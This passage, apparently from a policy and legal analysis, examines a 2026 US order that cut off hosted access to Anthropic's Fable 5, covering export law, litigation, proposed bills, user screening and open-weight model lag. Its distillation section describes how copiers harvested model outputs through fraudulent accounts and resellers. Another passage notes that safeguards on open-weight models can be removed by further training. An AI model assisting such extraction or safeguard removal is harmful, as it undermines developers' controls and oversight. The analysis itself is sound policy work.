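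So for the most capable models, the system resembles licensing. Unlike a satellite operator, an AI developer can't read the rules unless officials show them to it. But it may be able to negotiate terms that a fixed rule would not allow. Whether any of this is lawful depends on what the export statute covers.

### Political targeting

Suspicion of political motives was understandable. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and declared it a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American business. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable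 hacking capabilities.

Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune (2026). His denial alone is weak evidence, since he would have been unlikely to admit one, but some other evidence supports him. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Relations between Anthropic and the government had improved in April, when they worked together on Glasswing. Within two weeks, officials had also delayed a model from OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the White House.

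The last of these facts counts against the view that the administration only wanted to hurt Anthropic. It counts less against the milder claim that hostility made officials quicker to distrust the company and harsher when it hesitated. OpenAI got a request while Anthropic got an order, but Anthropic had already released its model and had not agreed to withdraw it, so politics was not the only difference between the two cases. The milder claim is plausible, especially given the remark about Moussouris, but establishing it would require internal messages or testimony. In *Locked Down*, Leicht attributes such moves less to malice than to "mad executive scrambles", and the shifting explanations for the order fit that description well.

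### A power without a statute

Rozenshtein thinks the government's legal authority was plausible, but that Congress should set standards and a procedure if Washington intends to switch models on and off. Anthropic wants a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". War on the Rocks argues that the affair showed that the voluntary approach was failing, and calls for the kind of review body that the June 2 order was written to avoid. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote. Kessler, by contrast, told the House that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

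Lawmakers would be unwise to design such a law around this one order. Neither side disputes the letter or the shutdown, so the order does show that a government can have a popular hosted model shut down worldwide in an evening. But it doesn't show whether the shutdown prevented any attacks, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with Fable 5 in those 18 days. Anthropic's response is also weak evidence of how other developers would respond. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was already fighting the Pentagon in court, so it had strong reasons to settle quickly. A company with less to lose might have sued, or kept serving Americans whose citizenship it could verify. GPT-5.6 is not an independent second case, because OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic.

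Even a good statute might limit officials' orders but not their requests. The limits in satellite law did not apply to the request that Planet Labs received, and AI developers have at least as many reasons as Planet Labs did to agree to one. If a law limited only orders, officials could still handle the next model as they handled GPT-5.6, so Congress would probably have to require them to record their requests and eventually disclose them.

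## Is using a hosted model an export? Legal texts and court cases

Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's letter within five hours, so no judge had to decide whether the letter was lawful. A judge would have had to consider whether Anthropic exports anything when a programmer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question and reads the answer. Under the rules in force in June 2026, it probably doesn't. The government has a much stronger case for controlling the model's weights, which could be sent abroad as a file.

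### The two authorities in the letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited one section of the export statute, ECRA, and one section of the regulations, the EAR. The statutory section, 4817(b)(1), allows the department to impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. However, it covers technologies that several agencies have identified together in a process that includes public comment, and the June letter had not gone through interagency review. The department could reply that in 2018 it requested comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI. But listing a whole field as a candidate falls well short of finding that one model is essential to national security.

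According to Mayer Brown, section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. A Chinese intelligence unit that used Fable 5 to look for flaws in American power stations would be such a user. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking skills gave the department a factual basis for this worry.

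But Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person in every country, including the programmer in Toronto and the staff of Britain's AISI. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that is-informed letters in the chip industry have usually concerned particular customers.

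The best defence of the wider order is that Chinese intelligence officers don't sign up under their own names. An officer could open an account with a Canadian payment card, so a ban on users who say they are in China would stop almost nobody. That is a good practical reason for a wide order, but the regulation lets BIS require a licence for "specific" exports, and a requirement that covers nearly everyone outside the United States is hard to call specific. An officer could also use a stolen American account, which the letter did not restrict.

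### What a user receives

Even if both authorities were sound, they would cover only exports, re-exports and transfers. Lutnick's letter described an export as sending or taking a model out of the United States, or releasing it to a foreign national. When the programmer in Toronto uses Fable 5, the model stays in the United States and only its answer is sent abroad. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy institute, finds it unclear whether "sending or taking" was meant to include use over the internet. Anthropic evidently assumed that it was, since it closed the service to users.

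For a foreign national inside the United States, the question is whether Anthropic has "released" the model. Since 2016 the EAR have defined release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of either. When BIS adopted that definition, it explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access. For example, a visitor who walks past a lithography machine hasn't received its design. A Fable user sees even less, because the weights, architecture and source code are hidden. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange of prompts and answers as a release.

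The rules on deemed exports support the same conclusion, because they exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run. An American company may therefore let a foreign employee in Texas run a finished program even when it would need a licence to show her the source code. The exclusion is based on the assumption that using a program doesn't teach someone how to make it.

BIS applied similar reasoning to cloud services in three advisory opinions, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises. Under the 2009 opinion, if an engineer designs a turbine on rented computers and sends the design abroad, the exporter is the engineer, not the company renting out the computers. In 2011 BIS added that a cloud company doesn't need deemed-export licences for foreign technicians who could access customers' controlled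 data. The 2014 opinion dealt with the situation closest to a hosted model, in which customers ran a program in the cloud without downloading it. BIS concluded that "there is no export of software" in that case.

Companies can't treat these opinions as a complete set of rules. Latham & Watkins says each one depends on its facts, and BIS wrote all three before hosted AI models became a security concern. BIS may also change its position. But companies have relied on the opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. Courts would probably also give an unexplained change of position less weight than they would have before 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies about what a statute means.

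Another change in 2016 gives the government a possible way round the opinions. Companies may store controlled technology on most foreign servers without a licence if they encrypt it end to end. An export then happens only when a foreign person gets the "access information", such as a password or decryption key. Officials might argue that an API key is access information, so Anthropic exports the model whenever it issues one abroad. However, the programmer in Toronto can use her API key only to reach the service, not the file of weights.

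### The government's best arguments

Officials could first argue that the model is technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and nobody can use Fable 5 without its weights. The definition also includes the word "models", though Mayer Brown notes that the word has been there since at least 1996, long before anyone had systems like Fable 5 in mind. The argument works fairly well for weights. Harvard Law Review accepts that giving someone access to them is probably a release, so Anthropic may well have needed licences for foreign engineers who handled them.

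The argument doesn't settle the matter for customers, because calling something technology does not show that anyone has released it. Mayer Brown adds that the letter never identified the items for which the two models were supposedly necessary. A judge who accepted the argument might therefore uphold the letter as it applies to weights but strike it down as it applies to ordinary use.

Rozenshtein has suggested a theory that avoids this problem. Some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology, and Anthropic clearly releases an answer when it sends one. This matters for hacking because the EAR already control technology for developing "intrusion software", which can defeat a computer's defences. If Fable 5 wrote detailed instructions for such a program and sent them to a user in Moscow, the government would have a respectable case that somebody had exported controlled information.

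This theory could support a licence requirement for certain outputs, but it can't easily justify Lutnick's restriction on the models themselves, which withdrew help even with tasks such as payroll. Most answers contain nothing that export law controls, and Harvard Law Review observes that future answers don't exist yet, so a customer has at most potential access to them. The intrusion-software rules have exceptions for people who report flaws or respond to attacks, and the dispute over Amazon's bypass was about whether Fable 5 had done that kind of defensive work. It is also debatable who the exporter would be. Under the reasoning of the 2009 opinion, it might be the user who asked for the instructions, but a rental company's computers only carry out a customer's calculations, whereas Fable 5 would have written the instructions.

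The government could also point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If a Chinese company can train its own model on millions of Fable 5's answers, selling it access resembles handing over part of the technology. Anthropic would find this awkward to deny, because it has repeatedly warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers use distillation to extract its models' abilities.

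Harvard Law Review answers the distillation argument by comparing model access to object code. A skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from object code, though slowly and imperfectly, and the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't turn access to a model into a release. The comparison is limited because the exclusion applies only inside the United States, since sending a program abroad is an export in either form. BIS also chose to exclude object code and has never made such a choice about models. A better reply may be that distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so the risk might justify limits on customers who send them in bulk, but hardly on a customer who asks about one payroll program.

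Anthropic might also have relied on section 734.7 of the EAR, which exempts widely disseminated software. Harvard Law Review considers this defence plausible, since hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5. But Anthropic would have struggled to combine it with its main argument, that customers never receive the model. If that is true, Anthropic has not disseminated the model, and arguing that customers do receive it would make each use look more like a release.

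Other legal powers would have fitted little better. The Treasury's sanctions against Russia already cover some cloud services, so American law can restrict access. But those sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which requires the president to first declare a national emergency over a foreign threat. A 2019 emergency order on information technology was written mainly to keep foreign products out of the United States. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach within export law, in which BIS could publish the technical thresholds above which models concern it and put those models in a temporary category on the control list. Every developer would then know the rule, but BIS would still need to explain why using a listed model is an export.

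### Legion's lawsuit

An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, was the first to take these questions to court. The American start-up, which makes litigation technology, sued the government in Washington on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It had employees in Canada, so the letter applied directly to part of its staff. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It wanted the court to cancel the order, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it also planned to ask for an injunction in the meantime.

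Legion had a good argument about the text but would have found it hard to win. Most people who challenge a federal agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set aside a decision that is poorly reasoned or has no legal basis. Congress exempted most decisions under ECRA from that act. A customer therefore has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers, and courts seldom accept the second claim. Even a judge who doubted that using a model is an export might not have found the government's view plainly wrong.

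The government withdrew its controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case. American courts don't normally rule on an order that no longer affects anyone, but they make exceptions when an agency could easily repeat what it has stopped doing. Legion could have argued for an exception because Lutnick had reserved the right to restore the controls. But the start-up had regained access to the model and had little reason to pay for more litigation. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers as insisting that the case was "never just about Legion", but its end left the legal question open for every other customer.

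### The supply-chain ruling

The case Anthropic won in 2026 concerned the Pentagon's earlier decision to call the company a supply-chain risk. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. It also found that they had misused the procurement law, which Congress passed to keep adversaries from sabotaging military computers.

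The government's evidence was thin, and Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum written after President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced the ban. A Pentagon official first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once it was installed on the Pentagon's systems, and nobody disputed this. The government then said that its real worry was a malicious update. The day after the designation became final, the same official emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

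Her finding about installed models confirms in one case how much the form of delivery matters. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from the public in an evening, but it couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts, and its usage limits on the military's copy of Claude existed only in a contract, with no technical means of enforcing them.

The ruling doesn't show that the June letter was unlawful, because Lin didn't rule on export law. The Commerce Department was among the agencies that lost on the constitutional claims, but the case against it was about how it carried out Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products. Several of Anthropic's other victories depended on the APA, which would be largely unavailable against an export order. Lin also rejected a claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The California decision did not cover the whole dispute, since Anthropic had filed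 a separate complaint about a related procurement law in an appeals court in Washington, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*.

A retaliation claim would still be possible against an export order, because such a claim rests on the Constitution. Anthropic could have cited Hegseth's celebration of the letter and the changing explanations for it. The government would have had a better answer than it gave Lin, because in June it had a warning from Amazon and an NSA assessment. Lin found that no urgency excused the Pentagon's failure to hear Anthropic first, but a newly released model that someone might use for hacking is a more believable emergency.

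### Compliance before judgment

The law is a poor guide to who keeps access, because the government can impose and lift a restriction in the time a court takes to act. Anthropic sued over the supply-chain designation on March 9. Judge Lin provisionally blocked it 17 days later, which is fast for a federal court, and issued her final ruling five months after that. The June suspension lasted only 18 days. If Anthropic had sued on the night of the letter and the case had moved at the same speed, the judge would have acted at about the time the government lifted its controls.

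A judge can act within days in an emergency, but the company has to decide whether to comply with the letter before then. Anyone who wilfully breaks the export rules risks up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each violation. With Fable 5, each foreign customer might have counted as a separate violation. A company's lawyers could therefore be 80% sure that a letter is unlawful and still advise it to comply.

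Statutes and rulings can therefore show who would probably win a lawsuit, but not whether anyone will file one. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after a request, which was not an order it could challenge. Weak legal authority may still have mattered in private, perhaps by making officials more willing to settle, but no public document shows that it did. For customers, knowing how long a provider would refuse to serve them while it waited for a judge is more useful than knowing who would win.

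### Are weights or answers speech?

The courts that considered encryption software in the 1990s gave source code some protection because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. Model weights are further from speech, because nobody learns an idea by reading billions of numbers. A developer that publishes its weights could reply that this is how it shares its work with researchers, who study and modify the weights. Anthropic could hardly have made this argument about Fable 5, because it keeps that model's weights secret.

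A model's answers look more like speech because they are words, but it is unclear whose speech they are. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit over a chatbot made by Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that its output was speech. The people who read the answers have a stronger First Amendment claim. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it, because the law burdened Americans' right to receive it. An American historian who uses Fable 5 to understand old letters could claim a similar right. The programmer in Toronto could not, since the Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens abroad have no First Amendment rights. Foreign nationals who live in the United States generally have them.

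Legion based a related argument on an amendment to IEEPA that protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from sanctions. According to Harvard Law Review, the export regulations contain no such protection. However, section 4817 of ECRA, which Lutnick cited, exempts technology that IEEPA protects, so the argument may apply to part of the letter's legal basis. No court has decided whether a model or its answers are informational materials.

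The government would argue that it was regulating what Fable 5 could do, not what it could express. The Supreme Court has given officials considerable discretion on security matters. In 2010 it upheld a law that bans Americans from giving terrorist groups even training in peaceful skills. An order against working attack code would therefore have a good chance of surviving. An order that also stops legal research and help with poems is harder to defend, because it blocks so much that is unrelated to the danger. The government could still answer that it left Americans free to use Fable 5 and that Anthropic cut them off, much as it could have said that Adobe cut off its own customers in Venezuela.

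### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, five months before the letter, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, on the premise that existing law did not clearly cover remote access. The bill would add remote access to ECRA alongside exports, so that BIS could require a licence for it.

The bill's supporters were mainly worried about chips. A Chinese company barred from buying Nvidia's best chips can rent time on them in another country's data centre and train a model there. IAPS cites reports of rentals equivalent to 670,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would increase China's advanced computing power by about 60%. In the debate recorded in *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026), one member gave such a rental as an example, and another argued that a buyer who can't purchase a chip shouldn't be able to rent it.

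Several sponsors made statements that would hurt the government in a case like Legion's. Representative Mike Lawler, who wrote the bill, told the House that export controls "do not apply to remote access". According to Latham & Watkins, Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsored a similar bill in the Senate, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train models on American-controlled chips over a network. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Lutnick claimed a power Congress had not yet granted. The bill is weak evidence of that, because judges give little weight to what members of a later Congress think an older law means, and lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has.

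Whether the act would cover hosted models depends on which version becomes law. The House text applies to any foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network, if the Commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It is not limited to users from particular countries, although one supporter told the House that the bill covered only those from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. IAPS concludes that the text appears to cover finished software that people use online, which would include AI models. If the model is an item under US export jurisdiction, a future secretary could require a licence for the programme in Toronto's payroll office as well as for a military laboratory in Beijing.

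The Senate text is much narrower. It covers only customers connected with the four countries, including Hong Kong and Macau, and only rented infrastructure, meaning computing power on which customers run their own software. IAPS thinks the limit to infrastructure is too narrow even for controlling access to chips, because a Chinese company could avoid it by training its model on a managed platform. It wants the Senate to include such platforms, and says Congress should carefully define what BIS may control if the law is also to cover finished models.

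An earlier version of the Senate bill passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The current bill was awaiting action in the Banking Committee in March 2026, and after the June letter IAPS was still urging the committee to amend it. BIS has since used its existing powers to deal with part of the problem, in its November 2026 rule on chips for data centres. That rule applies when the chips are shipped, so BIS does not have to claim that renting them is an export.

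### Three bills on blocking a model

Congress could also let officials block a dangerous model without asking whether anyone had exported it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would do this through a new regulator in the Commerce Department. None had become law by early December.

| Bill | Who would test models | When officials could block one | Support |
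|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | When it is dangerous, but without binding federal safety standards | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Until they have approved its release | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | When it seems unacceptably dangerous; emergency orders also possible | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House |

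The FRONTIER Act had more Republican support at first. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it with Trahan and four other members on July 23. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that the July version would have overridden new state laws on matters such as outside audits and incident reports. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

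These bills address the danger better than export law does. If a model can help someone break into a hospital's computers, an American criminal could use it that way too, but an export control covers only foreigners. If officials could block a model directly, the provider also wouldn't have to sort its users by nationality. The drawback is that officials could openly take a model away from Americans, which ECRA does not let them do.

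The proposals would have changed the events of June in different ways. Under the MONITOR Act, Anthropic would have needed approval before it released Fable 5, so an argument about its safeguards might have happened before anyone depended on the model. But every new model would have to wait for approval, including those that turn out to be harmless. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would formalize what the administration already does. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding standards, so developers would be less certain about what counts as dangerous.

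The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing for an emergency like the one officials believed they faced. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says officials could stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The NSA's warning might have met that standard on June 12, but the standard would have been harder to meet two weeks later if, as Anthropic says, other public models could do everything in Amazon's report. The phrase doesn't specify whether a judge should compare a model with what attackers already have or consider its abilities alone, so the dispute between the incremental-risk and capability-based tests would probably continue in court.

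The draft's timing is also a problem. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. For much of that time, officials could halt a model without the standards and government evaluators that are supposed to inform the decision.

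## Whom a host can see and exclude

If officials block a model for everyone, its host doesn't need to identify users. An order to exclude only foreigners, or only people who work for a hostile government, works only if the host can recognise them. Hosts can see a great deal of what an account does but know much less about the person using it.

### What the host knows

| What the host observes | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
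|---|---|---|
| Account details | Name, email address, employer | Whether they are genuine |
| Payment | The card's country of issue; other accounts that use the same card | Citizenship |
| Network address | Rough location; links between accounts | The user's real location, if the traffic passes through an intermediary |
| Prompts and answers | Subject, language, level of skill | Why the user wants the answer |
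| Volume and timing | Automation; coordination between accounts | Whether a busy account belongs to an ordinary business |

The host knows even less when its customer is a business that serves other people. Suppose a software company in Denver builds Fable 5 into a payroll program and sells it in forty countries. Anthropic receives requests from the company's servers, under the company's API key, and may not know who typed the question. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that foreign employees and contractors may also reach a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents. Some companies' software switches to the newest model automatically, so they could use a restricted model without choosing it.

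The Denver company can sort these people more easily than Anthropic can, because it has personnel files on its staff and contracts with its customers. A host could therefore require business customers to exclude certain users, but it would have to trust them to comply, and they would need time to find every place where their software calls the model.

### Location and nationality

A host can apply a rule about location fairly easily because every request arrives from a network address, and commercial databases match addresses to countries. Software can check the address in a fraction of a second without asking the user anything. The check makes mistakes with travellers and with people who connect through another country, so it excludes casual users better than determined ones.

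A network address contains no information about citizenship, so Anthropic would have needed documents from Americans as well as foreigners to apply the June order as written. Most American driving licences don't prove citizenship, and only about half of Americans have a passport. Permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rules treat like citizens, would have needed different documents.

Identity checks are possible on a smaller scale. Since 2025 OpenAI has required some API customers to show a government identity document before using certain models. Checking everyone who uses a popular model would take much longer. As a hypothetical example, if 100 million people submitted documents, software approved 95% of them, and a person spent ten minutes on each of the rest, the manual review would take about 830,000 hours, or more than a hundred working days for a thousand reviewers. The suspension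 of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so at that rate a company that started the checks on the first evening could hardly have finished in time.

The checks would also create a store of sensitive data. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor. An AI company that linked passports to prompts would hold more revealing data, since people ask models about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Some legitimate users would refuse the checks, and others would fail them because their papers had expired or showed a former name. There is little public evidence on how often such checks wrongly reject users of AI models, so any estimate of the number is a guess.

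### Searching for rare users

A government worried about spies or criminals could ask the host to look for suspicious behaviour instead of checking passports. But even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when what it is meant to detect is rare, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has 100 million legitimate users and 10,000 users whom the government has good reason to exclude. A check that catches 90% of these targets and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate users would block 9,000 targets and a million legitimate users. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people blocked would be targets. For half of them to be targets, the check could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 legitimate users.

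The host could have staff review each flagged account before closing it. At ten minutes an account, a thousand reviewers would need about 21 working days to check a million accounts, and the targets could keep using the model in the meantime. A total shutdown, however, would affect 100 times as many people. Even an inaccurate check may be much better than none if the host blocks flagged accounts at once and restores them as reviewers clear them.

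A nationality check would not have this problem, because many users of an American model are foreign. Most of the people it blocked would be foreign, but nearly all of them would be harmless, like the programmer in Toronto, because nationality is a poor predictor of who is dangerous.

### Copying a model through its answers

The best evidence of what hosts can detect comes from their efforts to stop distillation. To distil a model, known as the teacher, a developer sends it many prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own model, the student, to answer those prompts more like the teacher. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts. The student can acquire abilities this way for much less than they cost to develop. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

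In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it made a larger accusation against Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce company. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports a letter in which Anthropic alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has also accused a fifth company, Z.ai.

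If the February findings are right, a host can learn a lot about some of its users. Anthropic says it linked accounts through network addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and that other companies had seen some of the same actors. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

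The same findings show that a host may notice copying late. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, but these companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and replaced those that Anthropic closed. Some of the traffic came through other companies' cloud platforms. The exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba average about 26 per account per day over 45 days, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A host could detect the copying only by comparing thousands of accounts, and by then the copier would have most of the answers.

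Anthropic's counts deserve some caution because only the company has the logs, so outsiders can't check how it decided which accounts were fraudulent and who owned them. It says the resellers mixed copying with ordinary customers' requests, so counting all requests from their accounts would overstate the copying. Counting only detected campaigns would leave out any that stayed hidden. Neither number measures how much a student model improved, because a million repetitive exchanges may improve it less than a few thousand well-chosen ones.

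Anthropic also has a stake in the conclusion. It supports chip controls, and argues that distillation explains much of the Chinese progress that critics cite as proof that those controls have failed. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that Anthropic wanted the government's help against Chinese copying, which existing export controls did not cover. But by making the accusation, Anthropic was also telling investors that competitors could copy part of its product cheaply, which was awkward for a company about to sell shares. Anthropic is therefore less likely to have invented the problem, though it could still have exaggerated the effect.

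The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard that effect is to measure. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, wrote that "we have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He didn't publish the information. Fable 5 had been open to the public for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot announced K3, which left little time for copying. But MiniMax's quick switch suggests that a company with its accounts ready could have used Fable 5 late in training.

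K3's test results offer evidence both for and against the claim that Moonshot trained it by distillation from American models, but they don't settle the question. K3 ranked above Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard run by the evaluation company Arena, whose chief executive told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models improve simply by learning from American ones. The Decoder, however, thinks distillation may explain K3's weak results in cyberattack tests. If K3 learned from Fable 5, it would have seen few good examples of such work, because Fable 5's filters blocked much of it. But CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, based its estimate of K3's cyber skill on a single test with 41 tasks.

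### How far behind are open-weight models?

Even if a host excluded exactly the right people, they could still turn to an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general estimate of how far such models trail the best hosted ones. It uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to find, for each open-weight model, the day when a publicly available closed model first scored as high.

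On December 3 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The 64-day figure better matches *m*, the waiting time in the earlier calculation, because someone shut out of Fable 5.1 would have waited that long for an equivalent by this measure. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

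Other estimates of the lag range from about three to ten months, partly because open-weight models are closer to hosted models in some skills than in others. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives an average lag in general ability of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, but about seven months in a test of reasoning from photographs of furniture assembly. On cyber skills, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched hosted models from six to seven months earlier.

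For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AISI tested models' cyber skills on 70 short tasks and in attacks on simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July the open-weight GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the long attack. AISI is less confident in the second figure because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

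The choice of tests matters as well. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind, whereas DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI used a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

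1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which lets it combine many tests into one scale. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4's odds of solving a given task. If V4 would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it more than 90% of the time.

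DeepSeek's published scores may all be accurate, and CAISI reproduced one of them. But on three mathematics contests, V4 scored 96–97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%, so those tests could hardly distinguish the two. On a programming test that CAISI had built and kept secret, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones.

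The gap can also be described by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best hosted models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones did, and that the length they could manage was doubling every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore log₂(1.74) × 5.5, or about 4.4 months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, points out that either kind of model is adequate for tasks under eight hours. The gap may therefore not matter to users with short tasks.

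| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index | 64 days at publication, 93 days on December 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Five fields, with some secret tests | 8 months |

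For a government worried about hacking, the cyber estimates and the secret tests are more relevant than a general index, and they suggest a lag closer to six months than three. All the estimates compare models that the public can use, or at least that testers know about. American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so their real lead is probably longer. But unreleased models don't affect how long a customer who loses access to a released model must wait for a substitute.

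### Controls after publication

Once a developer has published a model's weights, recalling them would mean finding and deleting every copy on private machines worldwide. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users can also remove the model's built-in safeguards by training it further.

The rules can encourage the publication of model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that this gave other countries a reason to prefer open models to escape American control. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's review framework doesn't cover open-weight models either.

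Computing power is the most promising point at which a state can still intervene. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. Few people own that much hardware, so most users of a model this large will rent it or use a company that runs the model for them. American Action Forum notes that computing capacity is concentrated in the United States and a few allied countries, which gives their governments some influence over who gets it. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China depends on foreign cloud computing. To exploit that dependence, officials have to monitor how customers use computers over time, and Tang and Tran expect this to require more day-to-day compliance work than blocking shipments.

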